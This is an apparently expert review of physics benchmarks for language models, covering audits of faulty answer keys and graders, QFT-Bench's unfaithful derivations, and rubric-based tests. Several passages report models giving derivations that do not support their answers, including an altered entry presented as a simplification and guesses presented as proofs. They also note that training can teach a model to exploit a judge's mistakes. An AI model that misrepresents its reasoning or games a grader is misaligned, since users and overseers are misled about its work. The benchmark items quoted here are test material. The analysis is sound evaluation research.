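| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
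| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

On HLE-Physics, the model's score rose by 31 points even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers. The whole increase came from removing 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in up to five attempts. It had already solved 104 of the remaining 116 at least once, so it was bound to do well on them.

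A fair score can't include questions without a valid answer, so this does not make the correction wrong. Sous and colleagues also note that the model often solved a question correctly when the reference solution was wrong, so the dropped questions are not all ones it would fail. But they don't say how often this happened, and nobody checked the 104 solved questions for flaws. The corrected score is best read as the model's result after flawed questions were removed only from those it was marked wrong on.

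The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is much better because the team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader and tools before and after the audit. The model gave about 12 more correct answers afterward.

Repairs can make a question easier, as happened when lists of conventions revealed the method in the synthetic problems on quantum field theory. One published repair from CMT-Benchmark does not look like a hint. The question lists four statements about a row of quantum magnets in a field. Statement (c) said that the correlation between distant magnets vanishes, which is false because a field that lines up all the magnets keeps even distant ones correlated. The model chose (a) and (b), which seems to have been right for the question as written, but the reference solution was (a) and (c). The expert changed (c) to refer to the correlation that remains after subtracting this common alignment,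 which does vanish, and limited (b) to the case without the aligning field. The correct answer became (a), (b) and (c), which the model then gave.

Not every model came close to a perfect score on the corrected CritPt. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, 28.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B had no tools, so the differences do not measure knowledge of physics alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.4%, which often appears next to the original 32.3%, is a pass@4 score. The comparable average is 87.5%.

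### What explains the jump on CritPt?

Repairs to the questions explain little of it. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges.

The choice of challenges can't explain much either. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges corresponds to 22.6 correct answers. Even if all of these were on the 56 audited challenges, the model would have scored only 40% there. If it failed the other 14, the Yale team's method would still give it 66% on the full test.

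That leaves at least 42 points that must come from how the two groups ran and graded the model. They differed in three ways.

CritPt's official solutions are private, so the reviewers derived their own. They could not tell whether an official solution was wrong, used a different convention, or was correct.

The grader is another possible explanation. Sous and colleagues think that most of the gap reflects differences in evaluation, and compare it to the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. The comparison is not very convincing, because CritPt's grading scripts check whether two answers are mathematically equal, so they should not reject a correct answer for being written in a different form. Wrong reference solutions and unstated conventions seem more likely causes, though nobody outside the CritPt team can check this.

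The third difference is the tools. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with tools enabled. The original score comes from a leaderboard that runs models without an agent harness, and Sous and colleagues do not state what tools those runs had. Tools could matter a lot, since running code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt in 2025. Running the model with and without tools, and grading each set of answers by both methods, would show how much each difference contributes.

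### How independent were the reviewers?

Reviewers for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were asked to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. On CritPt, they solved each challenge before comparing the model's answers with their own, which made the model's reasoning less likely to influence them. But only one expert worked on each challenge, and the rules allowed help from AI tools. An expert who relied on a similar model could have repeated its mistakes, and the audit would then have counted a wrong answer as right.

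The PhD students who reviewed the 250 rejected answers were less protected from bias, because they saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review along with the question. A fluent derivation can be persuasive, especially to someone who has not yet attempted the problem.

The audit's largest weakness is that nobody reviewed the answers that the graders had accepted on 252 questions. Some of these answers may be wrong, either because they matched a wrong reference solution or because a lenient judge accepted them. Since the reviewers checked only rejected answers, they could find only errors that had lowered the model's score. The corrected scores on those four benchmarks may therefore be somewhat too high.

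### The mistakes that remained

After the corrections, 45 questions remained on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Nineteen of these questions were from HLE-Physics. Sous and colleagues describe three recurring problems.

Sometimes the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. Physicists divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor to avoid counting it too often. The model correctly found factors of 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. In all four attempts, however, it reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists need the reciprocals far more often than the factors themselves, which may be why the model added the reciprocals.

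The model also missed cases that a question allowed. In one problem, it accepted the claim that a certain material is superconducting, even though the question allowed the rate at which electrons hop between atoms to be zero, in which case no current can flow. The model found that electrons could still form pairs, but pairing alone does not make a superconductor. In a CritPt challenge about light, it left out the complex phase of some parameters, which can change the sign of the result.

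In other cases, the model used a correct result where it did not apply. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path. The model used this rule to relate the fragments' landing points, but fragments can land at different times, and the rule only relates their positions at the same moment. On another question, the model copied a minus sign in three attempts from a paper that calculates a slightly different quantity.

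In these failures the algebra was mostly correct, but the model misread the question or made mistakes in checking its conditions. In early 2025, by contrast, models often dropped minus signs or stopped an expansion too early. The newer mistakes may be harder to catch in research than algebra errors, because recalculating each step would confirm the result.

### Similar results from other audits

In the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic describes its own corrected version of CritPt. Experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) because they were ambiguous or incomplete, or contained typos. The Yale team found flaws in a similar share of the challenges it audited, 38%. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version with tools, averaged over 16 attempts. This result supports the Yale team's, although Anthropic was testing its own model and used another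 of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge.

Two audits of other benchmarks avoid the problem of reviewing only rejected answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and the other models' scores rose by similar amounts. On questions whose wording or reference solution had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

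Physics had some of the largest gains in that audit. But among the physics questions that were not approved at once, reviewers judged only 30% of the problem statements valid, and they marked most of the rest as uncertain rather than wrong. The Yale team was more decisive, labeling 86 of 98 rejected answers as benchmark errors. Disagreements between its reviewers suggest that some of those labels are debatable.

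*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked a benchmark in which models write code for scientific research problems, many of them in physics. It found 263 defects in 65 problems. Of these, 192 caused the tests to reject correct code, and recognising 150 of those required specialist knowledge. The most common scientific defect was a convention that the question left open, as in the Kitaev challenge.

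When the team changed only the benchmark, keeping the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on individual steps rose from 58.2% to 98.3%, and its score on whole problems rose from 23.4% to 92.2%. The whole-problem score rose more because a problem counts as solved only if every step passes. If the tests wrongly reject one correct step in ten, a perfect solver passes a five-step problem only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

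The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro solved the most whole problems on the original test but came sixth on the corrected one. Faulty tests can therefore mislead even someone who only wants to know which model is better.

Hu and colleagues looked for code tests that were too strict or too lenient, and found only eight that were too lenient. This suggests that the Yale audit missed fewer errors that raised models' scores than it found errors that lowered them. But code tests differ from answer keys, so the ratio may not be the same for physics questions.

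### When a faulty grader gives out the rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the same faults affect what a model learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes them with two error rates. The false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. On average, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The advantage of being correct is therefore

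1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺.

In each full run of the test, PHYBench's grader accepted about 26 answers when roughly 78 were correct, so it rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers. If a model were trained with this grader, and the grader never accepted a wrong answer, correct answers would receive an average reward of about 1/3 instead of 1, while wrong answers would still receive 0. Training would be slower but would still favour correct answers.

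Experiments with random errors suggest that models can tolerate quite a lot of this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models with a verifier that made errors at set rates and recorded the highest average reward they reached on unit tests, which check whether code works:

| Correct answers rejected | 5% of wrong answers accepted | 30% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
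| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

When both rates are 50%, the verifier is no better than a coin toss, so 0.781 is roughly what a model reaches without any information about correctness. Compared with that baseline, a verifier that rejects half of correct answers does surprisingly well if it rarely accepts wrong ones. Nearly all the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

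The faults in physics benchmarks are systematic, however. The HLE-Physics question about four stars has the wrong reference answer, −√2, so a grader that follows it always rewards −√2 and rejects the correct answer. Suppose a model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) attempts the question 32 times, making the same mistake as the reference solution once and answering correctly the other 31 times. The mistaken attempt receives an advantage of +5.57, and the correct ones receive −0.18 each, so training makes the mistake more likely. If no attempt makes the mistake, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

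A grader that compares how formulas are written has a milder effect. If half of the attempts at the rope problem end in P/(3√6) and half in √6P/18, all of them are correct, but GRPO gives the first group −1 and the second +1. The model learns to write fractions the way the benchmark's makers do. Similarly, rewards on the Kitaev question would teach it to guess which convention the author had in mind. In both cases, its score would rise without its physics improving.

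Replacing fixed rules with an LLM judge would prevent many of these rejections, but a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Sous and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in training data and to use methods that tolerate them. The check from the quantum field theory experiment, which kept a problem only if a second model reached the same answer as the reference solution, is a partial safeguard. It would probably have removed the question about the stars but might have missed the one about the Kitaev model, because a second model could easily choose the same convention as the author.

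## QFT-Bench: correct answers with derivations that do not support them

Liu and colleagues checked both answers and derivations in QFT-Bench, their set of 75 quantum field theory problems. The Yale audit did not check whether a correct answer came with a sound derivation.

The problems range in difficulty from hard graduate work to easier research. Eighteen concern supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force carriers, and 15 concern conformal field theories, which look the same at every scale. The rest cover six standard topics. The team wrote some problems from scratch and adapted others from textbooks and lecture notes so that the answers would be hard to look up. They then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the draft problems and read its responses to find missing assumptions and unstated conventions. Every problem has a worked reference solution. The test covered 39 models,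 22 proprietary and 17 open.

### A program first, then a judge

A program extracts the model's boxed final answer and uses SymPy to compare it with the reference. One reference answer, for example, is

32h(h² − 5h/8 + hc/8 + c/16).

The answer 2h(16h² + 2ch − 10h + c) looks different, but subtracting one from the other leaves zero, so the two are equal. The program can't settle every comparison, because two correct answers may label their indices differently or use different gauges, which are equivalent ways of describing the same field. Whenever the program fails to confirm a match, Claude Opus 5 compares the model's solution with the reference solution and decides.

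| Model | Program alone | After the judge | Answers the judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 94.7% | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.0% | 74.7% | 8 |

The judge's grading determines the result for about a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and much of the ranking. For example, Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick tie on the program's score but are 20 points apart after the judge's grading.

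Three experts in quantum field theory checked 60 responses, four from each of 15 models. Opus 5 agreed with them about correctness in all but one case (98%), and GPT-5.6 agreed in 92% when it acted as judge. This is good evidence that the second stage mostly corrects the kind of grader error that ruined PHYBench's scores. The evidence would be stronger if the sample had included only answers the program could not match, since the program could presumably have graded many of the 60 by itself.

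Each of the 75 problems is worth 1.3 points, so GPT-6.1 Sol, with a perfect score, solved one more problem than five other models did. A model that fails 4% of such problems would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of solving all 75.

The remaining failures are also oddly concentrated. Twelve models scored above 95%, and nine of them missed exactly one of the six problems on renormalization, the procedure that removes infinities from a calculation. If all nine missed the same problem, its reference solution is worth rechecking.

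### Four kinds of wrong answer

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four categories:

- **Conceptual errors** use the wrong physics or the wrong method. GPT-5.6 Luna had to count the lines in a Feynman diagram, a drawing of how particles interact. It counted each internal vector line once, although such a line has two ends and uses up a place at two vertices.
- **Calculation errors** spoil a suitable method. GPT-5.6 Terra made the square of a Higgs particle's mass twice too large because it had not rescaled the field to its standard form.
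- **Strong-prior errors** replace the quantity in the question with a more familiar one.
- **Instruction-following errors** leave out the boxed answer or give a different quantity. Sonnet 5 correctly found both lowest-energy states of a model but did not box them, so it got no credit.

Kimi K3 made a strong-prior error in a problem about a gauge theory, a relative of electromagnetism with several kinds of photon. The problem defines a symmetry that includes a factor 1/e, where e is the strength of the interaction. The task is to find the conserved charge that belongs to this symmetry, in terms of an electric part Q and a magnetic part g. Kimi K3 derived

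Q/e + θeg/(8π²),

where θ is a constant of the theory. This is the reference answer. But the model then multiplied it by e, so that the first term became the usual electric charge, and boxed

Q + θe²g/(8π²).

The rescaled charge is the conventional one, but the question had already fixed the factor. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in the Yale audit when it added the reciprocals of symmetry factors instead of the factors themselves.

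Liu and colleagues compared the better half of the models with the rest. The last two columns below show their percentages multiplied by the average number of wrong answers per model, about 3.8 in the better half and 24.4 in the rest.

| Kind of error | Share of failures, better half | Share of failures, rest | Errors per model, better half | Errors per model, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 0.9 | 11.5 |
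| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Strong-prior | 23.4% | 13.4% | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Instruction-following | 31.5% | 20.8% | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Better models make fewer strong-prior errors, in which a model relies on a familiar formula. The share of these errors still rises from 13% to 23%, because conceptual errors fall much faster, to less than a tenth of their former number. Nearly a third of the better models' failures come from not following instructions, and some of these responses stopped before reaching a conclusion.

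The categories are rough. Luna's mistake, the paper's example of a conceptual error, could just as well be a slip in counting.

### The right determinant from the wrong entry

Kimi K3 replaced its derived result with a familiar one and lost the point because the question departed from the usual convention. When a question follows the textbook convention, the same substitution earns the point, and a check of the final answer can't detect it.

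Liu and colleagues therefore had Opus 5 judge whether each derivation supports the answer it ends with. A derivation is unfaithful if, for instance, two mistakes cancel, a sign changes without reason to match a known result, or the model derives one thing and boxes another. Skipped steps don't count against a model, and neither do slips that it notices and corrects. The unfaithfulness rate is

U / C,

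where C is the number of correct final answers and U is the number of those whose derivations do not support them.

The average over the 39 models is 7.2%. The four Llama models have rates of roughly 20 to 40%, while several of the strongest models are close to zero. The Llama models contribute between two and four points of the average, so the other 35 models must average around 4 to 6%.

One of the unfaithful derivations is Llama 4 Maverick's answer to the determinant problem whose reference answer appears above. In a two-dimensional conformal field theory, each state has a weight h, which acts like an energy, and the theory as a whole has a constant c, the central charge. Operators called L₋₁ and L₋₂ raise the weight by 1 and 2. A solver can therefore raise the weight by 2 in two ways, by applying L₋₂ once or L₋₁ twice. The problem asks for the Kac determinant, the determinant of the 2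 × 2 matrix of overlaps between the two resulting states:

| | L₋₂ once | L₋₁ twice |
|---|---|---|
| **L₋₂ once** | 4h + c/2 | 6h |
| **L₋₁ twice** | 6h | ? |

The missing entry is the squared length of the state that L₋₁ raised twice. The operator L₁ lowers the weight again, and the rules for these operators give the entry in three steps:

1. Applying L₁ once leads back to the state raised once, multiplied by 2(h + 1) + 2h = 4h + 2.
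2. Applying L₁ again leads back to the original state, multiplied by 2h.
3. The entry is therefore 2h(4h + 2) = 8h² + 4h.

*Modern Approach to 2D Conformal Field Theory* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the same entry. Llama 4 Maverick instead derived 28h² + 8h, but in the matrix it wrote 4h(2h + 1), which equals 8h² + 4h, and described this as a simplification of its result. The two expressions are not equivalent, since for h = 1 the derived entry is 36 and the one in the matrix is 12.

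The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus (6h)²:

| Entry | Determinant |
|---|---|
| 8h² + 4h (used) | 2h(16h² − 10h + 2ch + c) |
| 28h² + 8h (derived) | 2h(56h² − 2h + 7ch + 2c) |

Only the first determinant agrees with the reference answer. A physicist could have caught the error by setting c = 1/2, the value for a free fermion. The determinant should then vanish at the weights 0, 1/2 and 1/16, which *Lecture notes on conformal field theory* (2025) identifies with the three basic fields of that theory. The first determinant does, but the second vanishes only at h = 0, because its quadratic factor, 56h² + 1.5h + 1, is positive for every real h.

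### Did the model remember the answer?

Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have retrieved the answer from memory instead of calculating it. That is plausible for the Kac determinant, since the correct matrix appears in standard lecture notes.

Their other example points the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge of a theory with two fields and a parameter λ. Its last displayed expression simplifies to

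λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1) = 1,

which would make the central charge 2 for every λ. The response then mentions "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gives the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2. For λ = 2 this formula gives −26, one of the best-known numbers in string theory, so the model had very likely met it in training.

Experiments in mathematics offer a more direct test. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correct final answers. They call a sudden jump from confused reasoning to the right result a "miracle step". When they made the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound but successful reasoning. The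 model could often reach the answer without a derivation, especially on the problems with miracle steps. They consider guessing unlikely because the problems have many possible answers, though 64 tries is a generous allowance.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), whose measure of faithfulness Liu and colleagues follow, describes a case where the source of the memorized answers is known. It reports training Llama and Qwen models on only eight mathematics problems, whose answers a model can easily memorize when it sees them repeatedly. The Llama models soon earned full rewards on those eight but improved little on new ones, and fewer of their correct answers had reasoning that supported them.

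But memory is only one explanation. Of 131 cases of unsound reasoning that Mang and colleagues classified, only 21 were miracle steps. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, and 15 were mistakes that did not affect the result, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|.

Models also take unjustified shortcuts on problems they can't have seen. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found illogical steps behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested a single example for n = 2 and concluded that no solution exists for any n ≥ 2. To rule out memorised answers, they repeated the test on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. An automatic check flagged 17 responses,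 and manual review confirmed 14. A model can evidently guess a general result from a pattern and then present the guess as a proof.

A third possibility is that Opus 4.6 did the calculation correctly but wrote it up badly. It can reason at length before it writes its solution, and it may have tracked the signs properly there. A model can also remember a result and write a flawless derivation that leads to it. Opus 5 would count that derivation as faithful, because it is instructed to judge only whether the written steps support the answer. Liu and colleagues also exclude responses with too little working to judge, so a model that just writes down a remembered formula does not count as unfaithful.

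The unfaithfulness rate therefore measures how often the written argument is bad, but it is weak evidence about how often a model relies on memory. Asking the models for the 75 answers without reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did, would be a fairly easy way to learn more.

### A judge that often disagrees with experts

The judge is much less reliable on derivations than on answers. Opus 5 agreed with the experts about faithfulness on 73% of the 60 responses checked, and GPT-5.6 on 67%.

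Sixteen disagreements in 60 responses is a lot when the average rate of unfaithful derivations is only 7.2%. If the experts had found 7% of the derivations unfaithful and the rest sound, a judge that called every derivation faithful would have agreed with them 93% of the time. To produce 16 disagreements, either Opus 5 or the experts must have given at least eight of the 60 responses a label other than "faithful". Some of the disagreements may come from wrong answers in the sample, or from a third label for responses with too little working. Still, the true average could be well above or below 7.2%.

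Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people also differ about how large a gap an argument can have before it fails. *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about images, treats agreement between human raters as the most one can expect of any judge. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their experts agreed with one another, so 73% could be close to that limit or far below it.

The choice of judge can also change which models look best. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One model came first by one method and seventh by another. Two of the methods agreed on 73.1% of responses, almost the same figure as in QFT-Bench, but after correcting for chance, Young rates their agreement as only "fair". Young measured whether a model admits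 that a hint influenced its answer, so the numbers don't carry over to physics derivations. But they are a good reason not to rank two strong models by a difference of a few points in faithfulness. The gap between the Llama models and the rest is much larger, and the experiments with eight mathematics problems found a similar gap between Llama and Qwen.

Researchers can test a judge without relying on anyone's opinion by giving it reasoning with known flaws. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts from verified chains of reasoning and either replaces a step with one that does not follow or deletes some steps. The 75 reference solutions in QFT-Bench would be good material for such a test.

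### What changes as models get stronger

Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness rises almost linearly with accuracy, especially within a family of models. If their judge is roughly right, correct answers with unsupportive derivations barely inflate the best scores. A model with 74 correct answers, almost all supported by their derivations, would lose about one answer at most if the unsupported ones were excluded. Llama 3.1 70B solved 31 problems, but if 20 to 40% of those answers were unsupported, only about 19 to 25 would remain. Final-answer scores therefore understate the gap between weak and strong models.

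Some of the apparent gain in faithfulness could come from more polished solutions. The full reasoning of the leading proprietary models is not public, so the judge presumably read a finished solution or a summary, with the false starts removed. A weaker model that works everything out in its visible response has many more chances to contradict itself.

The strongest models may also have had little need for shortcuts, since they could manage nearly all of these problems. On harder material, good models have reasoned less soundly. Mang and colleagues collected 32 mathematics questions that their small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Mang and colleagues had picked questions that invite this failure, so the rates are not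 typical, and today's models are better. But the order of the models fits the trend in QFT-Bench, and the high rates suggest that unsound reasoning depends on how hard a problem is for the model as well as on the model itself. A near-zero rate on 75 problems that a model can already solve is therefore weak evidence about its derivations for problems it can barely solve.

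## Tests of hidden steps and changed conditions

A correct answer also may not show how well a model understands an argument. Physicists leave out steps that they expect colleagues to fill in, and a model may repeat such an argument without being able to supply the missing steps. QFT-Bench did not test this, because its judge looked for unfaithful derivations and did not mark models down for skipping steps. A correct answer also doesn't show whether a model could adapt its argument if an assumption changed. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 each test one of these abilities.

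### Twelve questions about unstated steps

In *Grading the Unspoken*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected twelve claims from quantum field theory and string theory that physicists often repeat without the full reasoning, and asked ten models to supply that reasoning.

One question is why U(1) Chern–Simons theory can be bosonic only when k, the whole number that labels its versions, is even. The theory describes particles confined to a plane, including those in Laughlin's fractional quantum Hall effect. A version is bosonic if all its local particles are bosons, which have whole-number spin.

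The argument depends on two facts. A particle of charge q has spin q²/(2k), and carrying a particle of charge m once around a particle of charge n multiplies the wavefunction by exp(2πi·nm/k).

1. The particle of charge k has spin k²/(2k) = k/2.
2. If k is odd, this is not a whole number, so the particle is a fermion.
3. Carrying any other particle around it multiplies the wavefunction by exp(2πi·m) = 1, which changes nothing. The fermion is therefore a local particle, and the theory is not bosonic.

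Step 3 is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it. The particle of charge 1 has spin 1/(2k), which is never a whole number, so no value of k would work if every particle counted.

Experts graded each response on five levels:

| Level | What the response must do | In this question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make a correct final claim | Agree that k must be even |
| 1 | Identify the relevant concepts | Distinguish bosonic theories from those with fermions |
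| 2 | Connect them in a chain of reasoning | Explain that odd k gives fermions |
| 3 | Supply the steps that papers usually omit | Show that the fermion is local |
| 4 (bonus) | Add an example, a limit of the claim or another perspective | No fixed criterion |

Passing level 0 is almost automatic here because the question already contains the conclusion. GPT-4.1 passed level 2 by working out steps 1 and 2, but failed level 3 because it left out step 3.

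The paper prints part of GPT-5.2's response as a success at level 3. The response correctly looks for a local fermion but identifies it as the particle of charge (k + 1)/2. For k = 3 this charge is 2, and carrying a particle of charge 1 around the charge-2 particle gives a phase of exp(4πi/3). Since this phase is not 1, the charge-2 particle isn't local. The omitted text may correct this mistake. If it doesn't, the grader gave credit for a step that was present but wrong.

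The table shows how many of the twelve questions six of the models passed at each level:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

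Models did best on four questions that require an explicit derivation within a single framework, such as why string theory gives the same physics when two kinds of string motion are swapped. Six of the ten models passed level 2 on all four. But seven models passed level 3 on no more than three of the full set of twelve questions.

### A hint about the word "anomaly"

Yu and colleagues suspected that models often know the relevant physics but approach the question in the wrong way. They tested this by asking models to resolve an apparent contradiction between two common statements. The first is that a symmetry with an anomaly holds in classical physics but not in quantum physics. The second is that physicists can use a symmetry and its anomaly to connect a theory's behaviour at short distances with its behaviour at long distances. The statements seem to conflict because that connection is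 itself quantum mechanical.

The solution is that "anomaly" has two meanings. With a chiral anomaly, quantum effects destroy the symmetry's conservation law, so the symmetry no longer exists. With a 't Hooft anomaly, the conservation law survives, but the symmetry cannot consistently serve as the basis of a force the way electromagnetism's symmetry does. A 't Hooft anomaly is the same at all distances, so it can connect a theory's behavior at short distances to its behavior at long ones.

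The team then added one of two hints to the question. The first was to check whether the word had the same sense in both statements, and the second was to distinguish different notions of anomaly. The average number of levels passed rose from 1.8 to 2.6 with the first hint and 2.5 with the second. Qwen3.5 went from 0 to 4 with the first hint but only to 2 with the second, while GPT-4.1 fell from 3 to 1 with the first and to 2 with the second.

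Yu and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the right framing rather than the knowledge, since the hints contain no technical content. But level 2 of this question requires the same distinction that the hints suggest. Only three models passed four or more levels with either hint, and two of them had done so without one. The hints seem to have helped models more with identifying that there are two kinds of anomaly than with explaining the difference.

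Random variation may also have contributed. The scores appear to come from one response per question, and GPT-4.1's drop after a helpful hint is hard to explain otherwise.

Twelve questions are enough to show that a model can state a correct conclusion, and even a plausible chain of reasoning, without the step that makes the argument work, but they are too few to rank models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. The paper's finding that questions like the one about anomalies are the hardest is based on two questions, and four of the ten models account for nearly all of the drop. The models tested date from early 2026 or before. The best of them supplied the missing steps for eleven questions, so the failures at level 3 are not a general limit of language models, and newer models may well have fewer of them.

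### Scoring a solution as a graph

Expert grading is slow, so other benchmarks grade steps automatically. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents each reference solution as a graph in which every formula points to the formulas that follow from it.

Take the two blocks that hang over a light pulley. Their masses are m₁ and m₂, and the task is to find the string's tension T and the blocks' speed v after a time t. The graph could contain five formulas:

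- A: m₁g − T = m₁a
- B: T − m₂g = m₂a
- C: a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which follows from A and B
- D: v = at, which follows from C
- E: T = 2m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂), which follows from A and C

A program looks for these formulas in a model's solution. When it finds one, it also gives credit for everything that the formula depends on:

score = (formulas found + their prerequisites) / (all formulas).

If a solver writes only E, the program also credits A, B and C, and the score is 4/5. A program that counted only the formulas on the page would give 1/5. One that gave credit for everything earlier in the list would give 5/5, although the solver never found the speed.

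To compare two formulas, the program picks random values for all variables but one, solves both formulas for the remaining variable and checks whether the solutions agree. It repeats this several times.

GPT-5 scored 54.1% on steps but only 29.4% on final answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that grading only final answers severely underestimates reasoning ability. But part of the gap may come from the grader, because the Yale audit found that the benchmark marked many correct final answers as wrong.

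The step score also can't detect an unfaithful derivation behind a correct answer, although it does give partial credit when an answer is wrong. By design, every formula in a graph must lead to a final answer, so if a problem has only one final answer, a model that gets it right scores 100% however bad its derivation is.

For comparison, pairs of experts scored 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. The team used Kendall's τ to measure agreement with the experts; it is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program reached 0.346, so it put roughly two-thirds of pairs of solutions in the same order as the experts. An LLM judge reached 0.294, although it could only mark whole solutions right or wrong. With 70 solutions, the difference is too small to show which method is better.

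### PRL-Bench: points for answers and reasoning

In *PRL-BENCH*, Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks. Each task states a goal but leaves the method open. Each has several parts and gives points for correct answers and sometimes for intermediate insights. Models could run code but not search the web, and GPT-5 graded their responses.

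| Model | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.9 |

These scores are shares of points averaged over five attempts, not counts of completed tasks. For most models, the judge attributed about half of the errors to a wrong formula or physical model, but it classed 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors as incomplete or unsupported work.

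The published sample task shows how a rubric can penalise a valid approach. One part asks for the squares of two quantities, Dₓ and Dᵧ, on a square lattice, and for their symmetry relation. Both squares equal 0.2421, and each correct value earns one point. A third point goes to solvers who identify the lattice's fourfold rotational symmetry as the reason the values must be equal. A strict judge could withhold that point from a solver who calculates both values correctly and reports that they agree, even though the physics is sound.

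Another part requires calculating how fast a ground-state energy changes with a coupling. The twelve-digit reference answer comes from a tensor network, an approximation whose accuracy depends on its size, so a more accurate method could give slightly different digits. The judge's instructions set no numerical tolerance and make the reference answer and rubric the "sole gold standard".

A rubric can reduce this risk by listing more than one accepted argument. Yu and colleagues do this for the Chern–Simons question, where a solver can also pass level 3 by treating the three-dimensional spacetime as the boundary of a four-dimensional one.

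The sample task also has a simpler fault, which is that its last part is worth five points according to the heading, but the items listed for it add up to eight. The Yale audit of similar tests is good reason not to treat the score of 44.3 as a measure of ability until independent experts have checked the tasks and the judge.

### PHYRD: reproduce a result, then change a condition

A model may be able to reproduce every step of a standard argument and still use it where it no longer applies. *PHYRD*, released in October 2026, tests for this with two sets of problems. The 63 Reproduce problems require the model to derive a published result. The 43 Discover problems change an object or condition from a paper and state what stays fixed, and the model must work out what follows, which may not appear in the paper.

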